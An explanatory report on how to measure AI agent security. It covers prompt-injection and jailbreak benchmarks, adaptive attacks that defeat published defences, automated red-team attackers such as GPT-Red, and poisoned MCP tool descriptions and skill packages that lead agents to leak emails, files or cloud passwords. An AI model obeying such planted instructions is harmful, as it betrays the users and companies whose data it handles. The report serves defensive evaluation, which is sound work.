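Model size made little difference to security on b3, although larger models do better on most benchmarks. Bazinska and colleagues compared 34 models and found that, without reasoning, large models were not significantly more secure than smaller models in the same family, and were occasionally less secure. The most secure model was Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's small and cheap line. When models reasoned in writing before answering, size helped modestly, mostly between tiny and small models.

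Reasoning lowered the vulnerability score of most models that could run with or without it. The exceptions were two tiny models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. The researchers note that an earlier study had reached a different conclusion, and newer results suggest that the effect depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with that model in July, includes figures for the older Claude Opus 4.8 with its extra safeguards off. Reasoning cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing. A buyer therefore can't assume that switching reasoning on will make an agent safer.

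Bazinska and colleagues compared models' b3 scores with an independent index of how well models perform as agents and found that more capable models tended to be more secure. They suggest that better models are less likely to confuse the operator's instructions with text from outside. Yet the two most capable models in the comparison, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th for security. The index measures general ability rather than skill at hacking, and the correlation can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

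Models with closed weights, which customers can use only through the developer's service, mostly did better than models that anyone can download. The researchers point out that this comparison is uneven because a developer's service may add filters that a downloaded model lacks.

All 34 models are now old, so the paper's ranking is less useful than its method. Its most lasting lesson may be that security varies with the type of task. A model that was good at ignoring instructions hidden in documents was not always good at refusing to reveal its own instructions, so a company should look at the scores for tasks like its own.

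### Harm after the frozen moment

The b3 benchmark scores only the model's next output, but harm usually comes later. If the model outputs a request to send a file to a stranger, b3 counts the attack as a success even if the surrounding software would have refused the request. The benchmark can also miss an attack, because a model may write a harmless-looking note to its own memory and act on it after the scoring has ended.

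The chance that a model is hijacked at a single step can differ greatly from the chance that an attack succeeds over a whole task. If a theft requires the model to go wrong at three successive steps, with a 50% chance each time, the attack works about one time in eight. But an agent that reads twenty hostile web pages during a long task, with a 2% chance of obeying each, has a 33% chance of obeying at least one. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which they may well not be, since a model that has accepted one false claim may accept the next more readily.

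Bazinska and colleagues defend testing a single step by arguing that a model that is weak at one step will be weak over several. They add that testers can break a longer attack into a chain of snapshots, because each call to the model contains everything it needs. The first argument is reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't establish the probability of harm. The second works when testers know the steps in advance, but an agent that has started to go wrong may reach states that nobody thought to save. The researchers also acknowledge that their method cannot estimate how likely an agent is to retrieve the poisoned document. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot depended on that kind of retrieval.

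b3 also does not measure usefulness. A model that refused every request would get an excellent score, so the researchers advise buyers to read the results alongside tests of ordinary work.

### Jailbreaks and the resilience gap

For jailbreaks, the question is how much the model's refusals weaken under pressure. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, measures this as a "resilience gap". Testers put a set of hazardous requests to a model plainly and record the share of safe responses. They then disguise the requests with known jailbreak techniques and record the share again:

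resilience gap = safe responses to plain requests − safe responses to disguised requests

If a model responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 75% of disguised ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. This gap separates two failings that a single rate would combine. One model may do badly under jailbreaks because it rarely refuses even plain requests, while another may refuse reliably until somebody rephrases the question, which is specifically a security problem.

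The gap alone can mislead, though. A model that falls from 60% to 50% has half the gap of the model above but is far less safe, and a model that complies with everything has no gap. Testers therefore need to report the plain score alongside the gap. The gap also measures only the effect of the disguises they tried.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests alone, so a fair test also needs legitimate ones. Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, 61 requests that broke its usage policy and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as scanning a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each ten times. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the forbidden requests and helped with 99.82% of the permitted ones. Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line, refused slightly more of the forbidden requests (92.37%) but helped with only 91.55% of the permitted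 ones. None of these requests was a jailbreak, so the results show the kind of baseline from which a resilience gap is measured.

Resistance to malicious users and resistance to planted instructions do not necessarily improve together. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But in the company's tests of agents without extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

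### Prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5

Developers differ in how much they publish about prompt injection. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures. Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by surface (the kind of environment in which an agent encounters hostile text) and by number of attempts, from 1 to 200. OpenAI published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google reported only Gemini 3's improvements over earlier models.

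Opus 4.6's hijacking rates ranged from 0% to 78.6%, so a buyer shown only the lowest or highest figure would have thought the model either immune or useless. The 78.6% is probably the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded after many attempts, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and Anthropic's computer-use test for Opus 5 has 14 scenarios.

The Opus 5 card is more informative because it gives rates both with and without safeguards. The figures below are for the model with reasoning on. "Probes" are detectors that inspect incoming text for planted instructions, and "auto mode" adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

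| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Web browsing | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

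The rows are not directly comparable because the attack methods differed, so browsing may not be the weakest surface without safeguards, even though it appears to be. For coding, an automated attacker practised on the same scenarios with earlier models and then attacked Opus 5. For computer use, where the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the attacker trained on the test cases themselves. For browsing, professional testers supplied the attacks. Anthropic describes these conditions as generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and risk being detected with each attempt.

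Comparing several models on the same surface is more reliable, but their ranking still changes from one surface to another. Without safeguards, attackers broke Claude Mythos 5 in 8 of the 40 coding scenarios, fewer than Opus 5, but in 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios, far more than Opus 5. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in coding and browsing but worse in computer use.

Some of these results are noisy because so few attempts succeed. When Anthropic turned on the probes for Mythos 5 in coding, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't cause that rise, since a few lucky attempts can decide whether a scenario counts as broken.

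### Why fifteen attempts gain less than expected

Anthropic also reports results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with AISI, AISI's American counterpart and several developers, using 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across different models. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

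On this benchmark, Anthropic puts the chance of hijacking Opus 5 at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen. If every attempt had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in fifteen would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The reported figure is a third lower, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. Even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

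The calculation goes wrong by treating all scenarios as equally vulnerable. If scenario *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, the average chance after *k* independent attempts is

(1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to break and attacks on the other succeeded 5.6% of the time. The average over all 28 would still be 0.2% per attempt. After fifteen attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance of breaking the weak scenario, which averages to 2.1% across all 28, very close to the reported figure. Two or three weak scenarios would also fit if the true single-attempt rate were nearer 0.15%. Repeated successes in a scenario that has already been broken raise the rate per attempt but not the rate per scenario, so the simple formula overestimates the rate per scenario by more when successes are spread less evenly.

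Other models on the benchmark show the same pattern.

| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts, if all were equally likely to succeed | Fifteen attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Under the equal-chances formula, a 4.7% attack success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 would rise to more than 99% after 100 attempts, but The Decoder reported 63%.

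In the computer-use test, Opus 5 was hijacked in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one scenario. The rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine of the fourteen scenarios would have been broken. In the coding test, the rate per attempt was almost the same (0.56%), but attacks succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%), more than four times the share in the computer-use test (7%).

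This matters to the company with the mail-reading agent because its deployment is a single scenario. If its agent resembles the weak one in the computer-use test, an attacker who can try 200 times is almost certain to get through. If it resembles one of the other thirteen, the same attacker may get nowhere. The average of 0.54% describes neither case, and the company can't use it to work out which one applies. To find out, it would have to test its own agent with its own mail and tools.

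### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder wrote in its headline that the model "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser, but its report also noted OpenAI's statement in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

A result of zero still leaves room for a rate above zero. If attackers could really break a share *r* of such scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of seeing no break in 129 would be (1 − r)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence:

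r = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Dividing three by the number of scenarios, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. So the test result is consistent with attackers breaking anywhere from none of these scenarios to one in fifty.

Ten attempts on one scenario are not independent, so it would be a mistake to use the 1,290 attempts instead and lower the bound to about 0.23%. In the computer-use test, all 15 successful attacks came from one of the fourteen scenarios, and the other thirteen had none in 2,600 attempts combined.

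Even the 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as those in the test. Anthropic chose environments it had never used in training and ensured the model always saw the attack, which makes the test stricter than ordinary browsing. But it did not sample the environments at random from what customers do, and no formula can extend the bound to types of website or styles of attack missing from the collection, which an attacker would look for.

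The result of zero is also specific to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, where the company ran the test. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the same 129 scenarios. For Mythos 5, the safeguards reduced the number of broken scenarios from 71 to none, and most of that protection came from software around the model. Another company that builds its own agent on Mythos 5 would not necessarily get that software. But the figures without safeguards don't describe any product that Anthropic sells, since Cowork always runs with at least the probes.

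### Comparing models and judging products

Attack success rates are most useful for comparing models on the same test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the most resistant model from another developer) and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two versions of GPT-5.6 reached 30.4% and 43.9%. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

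The comparison is not perfectly even, because Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but ran the others through their public services, which may have had some. If they did, the other models had an advantage and the true gap is wider. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models people attacked when Gray Swan collected the attacks, which probably put it at a disadvantage by making the attacks unusually effective against it. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini's result directly with the others.

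Small differences in score are less reliable evidence than large ones. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the latest pair. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5 scored 2.8% and Mythos 5 scored 2.6%. If two versions of one model can differ by 0.2 points, Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 is weak evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant.

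None of these rates can establish that a product is secure. To turn one into a forecast, a company would need to know how many hostile messages its agent will read, how closely they resemble the benchmark's attacks, and what a hijacked model could do. If the agent reads 1,000 hostile emails a year and 0.2% of them work, it would be hijacked twice a year. That may be tolerable if the agent can only misfile mail, but even one hijacking would be too many if it can send out the company's contracts.

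## How the result depends on the attacker

An attack success rate describes a system and its attackers together. Suppose the company with the mail-reading agent tries 200 stored attack texts on it and all of them fail. A real attacker can send the same 200 texts and then write a new one, so for any set of scenarios:

share broken by the fixed list ≤ share broken by an attacker who has the list and can also write new attacks

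A fixed list of attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on the share of scenarios that can be broken, and the test result doesn't show how much higher the true share is. The success rate per attempt isn't a lower bound, because hand-picked attacks like b3's can raise it.

The gap can widen when developers use the list to build a defence. If they train a filter until it catches all 200 texts, it may learn only the phrases those texts share and still let through an attack worded like ordinary office mail. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that defences based on separating instructions from data miss attacks that manipulate the context.

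### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

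Three of the defences change the text around the user's request, three retrain the model, and four use a separate detector to screen text. The other two run a hidden check whose wording the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

The researchers used several kinds of attacker, each of which tried something, looked at the response and revised. In the search attack, a language model rewrote its earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress against a particular defence. Against one defence, they used the target model's internal calculations to choose words. They also ran a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, for people to attack the defended systems by hand.

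The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scenarios from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents that use tools. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
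| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect if tested only on the fixed attack. PIGuard resisted the search somewhat better than the other defences, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it on. The median covers only the scenarios that the search broke, so it makes the stronger defences look slightly easier to beat than they were.

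A model with no defence can look safe when tested on a fixed list of attacks. The standard template never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. The search also did better when the attacker knew how the defence worked, succeeding in 95% of scenarios against MELON on a Llama model, compared with 76% when the attacker had no information about the defence.

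Human attackers did better still. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search broke 69% of them. But this compares a group of people, often hundreds, with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

The competition's rates per attempt are harder to interpret. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 43.7% of the time with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable, but differences in who took part and how hard they tried could also explain the gap. Nasr and colleagues warn that entrants ranged from experts to beginners, and that some may have sent the same text repeatedly.

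Readers can't use the study to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers didn't test them all with the same attackers and benchmarks. Some of the attackers also had generous access. The search used the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing a company would not have. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before reading any outside text, because the attacks would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results count against the large class of defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring hostile text.

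Adapting an attack does not require a specialist either. The workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that ordinary AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, worked out the assumptions behind them and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates how much of this comes from learning and how much from trying more often. In each of its 21 scenarios, one model attacks and another defends. The defender might be a coding assistant that holds a previous user's password, or a reviewer deciding whether to accept a conference paper. The attacker writes a text, sees the defender's reply and the grader's feedback, and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round with no memory of the last.

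Three models played both roles, in 945 contests. Jain and colleagues then rescored the same contests as if they had ended earlier.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks, and success rates were still rising when the contests ended. The rates also depend on how replies are graded. A broader check, which looked for protected information anywhere in the reply, raised the number of attacks counted as successful from 108 to 152.

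To isolate the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts but hid their earlier attempts and the replies. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The formula for repeated attempts, which assumes the same chance of success on each attempt, can therefore badly underestimate how often an attacker who learns will succeed.

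The choice of attacking model mattered too. Gemini failed in 21.0% of contests when Opus attacked but in only 6.7% when GPT-5.4 attacked, the same rate at which GPT-5.4 failed against itself. A tester who had used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have rated Gemini and GPT-5.4 equally secure.

Jain and colleagues also tested what happens when successful attacks become a fixed list. They saved 62 winning sequences of messages and replayed them. The sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% on the other models. A model can therefore do well on a fixed list because the attacks were written for a different model. The 12% is an average, though, and the rate varied widely between pairs of models. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

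Another of their experiments shows that a defence can stop one kind of attack and have no effect on another. They added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. In two scenarios where attackers forged authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In the scenario with the previous user's password, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. If the test had included only forged authority, the paragraph would have appeared to stop every attack.

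These contests involved no real tools, and the grader looked only at what the defender wrote. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had just five contests, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single model's score.

### What human competitions add

Public competitions bring in far more people than a company could hire to test its own product. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk about one of Gray Swan's earlier contests, describes a month of attacks on 50 agents built on models from ten developers. Each agent had its own rules, such as never leaking company data or never granting unauthorised discounts. Entrants made more than two million attempts and produced about 60,000 violations.

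All 50 agents broke at least one rule, although by Zou's totals only about 3% of attempts succeeded. The gap between the per-agent and per-attempt rates is even wider than usual because each agent faced the combined time and ideas of a crowd of attackers.

Zou also reported that between 15% and 50% of the attacks carried over to other models, depending on the model. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on one product and then try them on another, which saves money and avoids alerting the real target.

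People can also find attacks that automated attackers miss. Jain and colleagues point out that a language model may refuse to write some attacks because of its safety training. But a competition is hard to repeat, because the next one offers different prizes and attracts different people. A lower success rate a year later might mean better agents or less determined attackers.

### GPT-Red

An automated attacker makes tests repeatable, because testers can run the same one against every new model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company trained to attack its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger one called GPT-Red.

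Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained an attacking model by self-play, starting from GPT-5.5. The attacker earned a reward when text it planted hijacked a defending model, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. The team used several defenders at once because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a single trick. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI's main reinforcement-learning runs for recent GPT-5 models.

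GPT-Red can usually alter one thing the target reads, such as a search result or an email, and can test drafts of its attack on the target a limited number of times. It sometimes also has access to the target's full record of actions and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, which an outsider would not normally have.

On scenarios copied from Gray Swan's later competition, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for humans, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (Wallace and colleagues, 2026). Human attackers did much better in the study by Nasr and colleagues, where they broke everything, but that study counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded. The OpenAI comparison appears to replace individual human-written attacks with new ones. GPT-Red could also practice on the target, and GPT-5.5, which could not, did about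 as well as the humans. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it, also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

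OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The trained model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. That is a real improvement against the attacker used in its training. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks, types of task and a whole domain that they had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. Grading errors account for some of the shortfall. The same model's figure on Gray Swan's benchmark was 20.0%, but that test differs in more than the attacker, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.05% would overestimate the model's resistance.

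Wallace and colleagues also reran the human attacks from Gray Swan's competition on GPT-5.6 and, after correcting one grading mistake, found that none worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, they reported only that the success rate was "below 4%". GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its failure to break a model in those areas would be weaker evidence that the model is secure. Because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, outsiders can't use it to check the company's results or to test other developers' models in the same way.

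### Success as a curve against cost

If a stronger or more patient attacker always gets a higher attack success rate, a published rate needs to be reported with the attacker's budget. Many published rates are not based on comparable budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that jailbreak evaluations often run each attack method with its original search settings, so one method may query the target far more often than another.

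Testers could give every attacker the same fixed budget. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does this by planting one intervention in each task and testing every defence against it. This makes the comparison fair but excludes adaptive attackers. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) instead proposes measuring each defence over a range of attacker budgets, because a strong defence should weaken only slightly even when the budget grows greatly.

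The result is a curve showing the share of scenarios an attacker breaks at each level of spending. The example here uses invented figures for two systems, A and B.

```
Scenarios broken
100% |
 90% |                                           A
 80% |
 70% |
 60% |
 50% |                                 A
 40% |                                           B
 30% |                       B         B
 20% |             B
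 10% |   B                   A
  0% |   A         A
     +------------------------------------------------
        $10       $100     $1,000   $10,000   $100,000
                  Attacker's spending
```

An attacker with $1,000 to spend breaks 10% of system A's scenarios and 30% of system B's, so A looks safer. With $10,000, the attacker breaks 50% of A's scenarios and still 30% of B's, so B looks safer. System A might have a filter that stops every familiar attack but lets almost anything through once an attacker finds its weakness. System B might have a few badly protected tasks that an attacker can break with little money, and strict limits on what the agent can do in the rest.

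Which system the company should buy depends on who is likely to attack it. Criminals who email thousands of firms will spend very little on each, which favours A. A rival who wants one valuable contract might spend $10,000, which favours B. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues propose letting agents attack a benchmark within a set budget. This would measure only one point on a curve like this one, so the choice of budget could determine which system is judged more secure.

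Real curves can cross as well. In Jain and colleagues' results, attackers had broken Opus in 23 contests and GPT-5.4 in 21 after ten rounds. After fifteen rounds, the counts were 25 and 30. These differences are too small to establish which model is safer, but they show how stopping at ten rounds rather than fifteen could change a ranking.

### Attempts, hours and money

The easiest way to measure an attacker's effort is to count attempts. But a person may spend an hour on one attempt while a program makes hundreds, as Nasr and colleagues warn, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal effort. Hours of expert work would be a better measure for human attackers but a worse one for automated attackers. Testers can measure both in money if they include wages as well as computing. Prize money is a poor substitute for that total. Nasr and colleagues' competition had $20,000 in prizes, or $500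 for each of its 40 challenges, but most entrants' work went unpaid.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the estimated dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, meaning one that works reliably across many requests. In simplified form, the cost is a product:

expected cost ≈ price per query × queries needed to test one candidate × candidates tried per success

Suppose a query costs 2 cents, a reliable test of one candidate attack takes 100 queries, and one candidate in 500 works. An attacker who tests every candidate in full then spends $0.02 × 100 × 500 = $1,000 on average. A cleverer attacker would first try each candidate on five queries, for $50, and fully test only the promising ones. If 20 are promising, the full tests cost another $40, for a total of $90. The same model therefore appears about eleven times weaker against the second attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard*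 gives separate estimates for the two kinds of attacker for this reason.

Even a good estimate covers only the discovery of a jailbreak. Once someone has found a reusable one, others can copy it with almost no effort, so the difficulty of finding it protects a model only until the jailbreak spreads.

### Whether cheaper attackers make the figures worthless

One objection to measuring security in dollars is that the figure will soon be out of date. Automated attacks are already cheap. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests, reports that generating each attack costs 32 to 39 cents, whether or not it succeeds. At that rate, $1,000 would pay for more than 2,500 attempts. Attackers are also getting more out of each query. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of practice queries.

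The objection holds for any permanent claim, such as "this agent costs $10,000 to break". Cheaper queries help attackers against every system, but they can still change which system is safer if the curves cross. If prices fall tenfold, both curves in the chart move one column to the left. An attacker with $1,000 can now break 50% of A's scenarios and still only 30% of B's, so B has become the safer choice although neither system has changed.

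Publishing the whole curve partly solves this, because readers can look further right to see what would happen if attacks became cheaper. If testers also publish the number of queries and the hours of work, others can recalculate the cost at new prices, but recalculating can't account for attackers becoming more skilful. More money also doesn't always buy the same improvement. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more of Cybench's hacking tasks as their budgets rose, but the gains were very uneven.

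Testers therefore have to repeat the measurement with new attackers while keeping the old ones. If last year's attacker does worse against this year's agent, the agent has improved, at least against that attacker. If this year's attacker does better than last year's against the same old agent, attacking has become easier. The falling success rates OpenAI reports for GPT-Red across successive models are a comparison of the first kind, but it favors the newer models because they had trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.

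Some of the obstacles an attacker faces won't shrink as computing gets cheaper. A service that closes accounts after suspicious requests forces a jailbreaker to keep opening new ones, and an attacker who emails a company's AI agent gets little feedback, however cheap the attacking model is. Most of the tests above gave attackers that feedback. For an agent whose attackers can't see its replies, testers should measure a separate curve without feedback.

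## Assessing third-party tools and add-ons

Someone who wants to hijack the company's mail-reading agent can publish a useful-looking tool and wait for an employee to install it, instead of sending the agent an email. Agents get many of their abilities from software their owners did not write, often from public directories where anyone can post. An honest author's tool can also be dangerous if a mistake in its code lets an attacker in, so an assessor has to look for both carelessness and malice.

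### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Suppose the company adds a calendar to its agent through an MCP server. The agent's software connects to the server and requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the inputs it accepts. The software adds this list to the text the model reads. When an employee asks for a meeting with a supplier, the model chooses a tool by its description and writes the inputs, such as the date and the guest's address. The server then runs the tool's code and returns a result, which the model also reads.

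A tool's code may contain ordinary flaws. A tool for reading files in one folder might accept a file name that leads outside it, which is called path traversal. In command injection, a tool passes unchecked input to the operating system, so an attacker can craft input that runs a command of their choice. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 public vulnerability records and validated 24 as MCP flaws. Most were path traversal, command injection or other ways of running an attacker's code remotely. Such bugs are much older than AI agents, but an attacker can now try to exploit them by planting text that leads a model to pass crafted input to the tool.

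A tool's description creates a different risk, because the model can treat text in it as instructions. A malicious calendar server could add a sentence to its tool's description saying that every outgoing email must be copied to a certain address. The model might follow that instruction the next time it uses the company's own mail tool, even if nobody ever uses the calendar tool. The protocol doesn't check whether a description matches the code behind it.

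*MCPTox* (2025), the first public benchmark for poisoned tool descriptions, tested 20 agents using tools from more than 45 real MCP servers. How often models obey planted instructions depends heavily on how the attacker writes the description. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) tried several existing attacks on two SecAlign models, which were trained to resist such instructions. The attacks succeeded in 0–4% of 75 cases taken from MCPTox, but in 6–39% of cases from another benchmark, MCP-SafetyBench, where the descriptions embed the instruction in a persuasive story. The second benchmark has only 18 cases, so 39% represents seven successes.

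### Skill packages and tools that change after approval

A skill package needs no server. The model reads the package's instructions when it uses the skill, and the agent may run the bundled scripts with its own privileges, so an attacker can hide harmful content in the instructions or the scripts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation", so the package can leak data without containing any malicious code.

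Attackers seem to put most of their effort into the instructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, catalogued 632 harmful elements in 157 malicious skills and found 84% of those elements in the instruction files. An attacker can also spread the harm over several files. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, describe a troubleshooting skill whose instructions ask the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A configuration file adds the user's cloud passwords to the bundle, and a script sends the bundle to the attacker. Each file looks reasonable when read alone.

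Even a careful review covers only the version the reviewer saw. The operator of an MCP server can offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then change it, which is known as a rug pull. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tests for this by requesting a server's tool list twice, the second time after 30 seconds or after calling a tool. The test reports a problem if a tool's name or schema has changed without the notice that the protocol provides for, but it would miss a change made a week later.

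A company can do better by storing a fingerprint of the approved list of tools, including their descriptions, and having its software refuse any tool whose entry later changes. This would not detect a change to a tool's code if the description stayed the same, because the code runs on somebody else's machine. With a skill package, the company can keep its own copy of every file, although a skill that downloads more code when it runs can still change.

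### Reviewing a server's source code

Finding an unpublished flaw in a server requires semantic evidence rather than version matching. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, described by Yang and colleagues at Zhuque Lab, uses language models to look for such flaws and divides the review into three stages.

If the company submitted the calendar server's code, the model would first gather information about the project, including the server's purpose and how its parts fit together. It would then read the code for flaws, for example by following a meeting's title from the tool's input to wherever the program uses it. If the title reached a system command unchecked, the model would record a possible command injection. Finally, it would review these candidate findings, discard those that look like false alarms and report the rest with their evidence, severity and a suggested repair.

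Within each stage, the model decides what to examine, opens or searches files, reads the result and decides what to do next. Large projects contain more text than a model can read at once, so the software replaces older parts of the record with a summary. This makes long reviews possible, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

The model works from ten rules written in ordinary language. Each rule defines a type of flaw, describes the code that suggests it, and lists when the model should not report it. For instance, the model should drop or downgrade a flaw that an attacker can't reach over a network. These exclusions take up much of the text because, according to Yang and colleagues at Tencent, models that audit code tend to report too much.

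### Testing a live server

The company often can't get the source code and has to test the server while it runs. AI-Infra-Guard requests the tool list, picks out tools that look dangerous and calls them with test inputs, using harmless markers when checking for leaks. It also checks the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions.

The auditor evaluates only the server's responses, because it generated the hostile inputs itself and their presence in the record proves nothing. Returning the contents of a database in response to a hostile request is evidence of a flaw, but merely repeating the request is not. Live testing covers only the behaviour that the test inputs trigger, so it would miss a tool that starts stealing data a month later.

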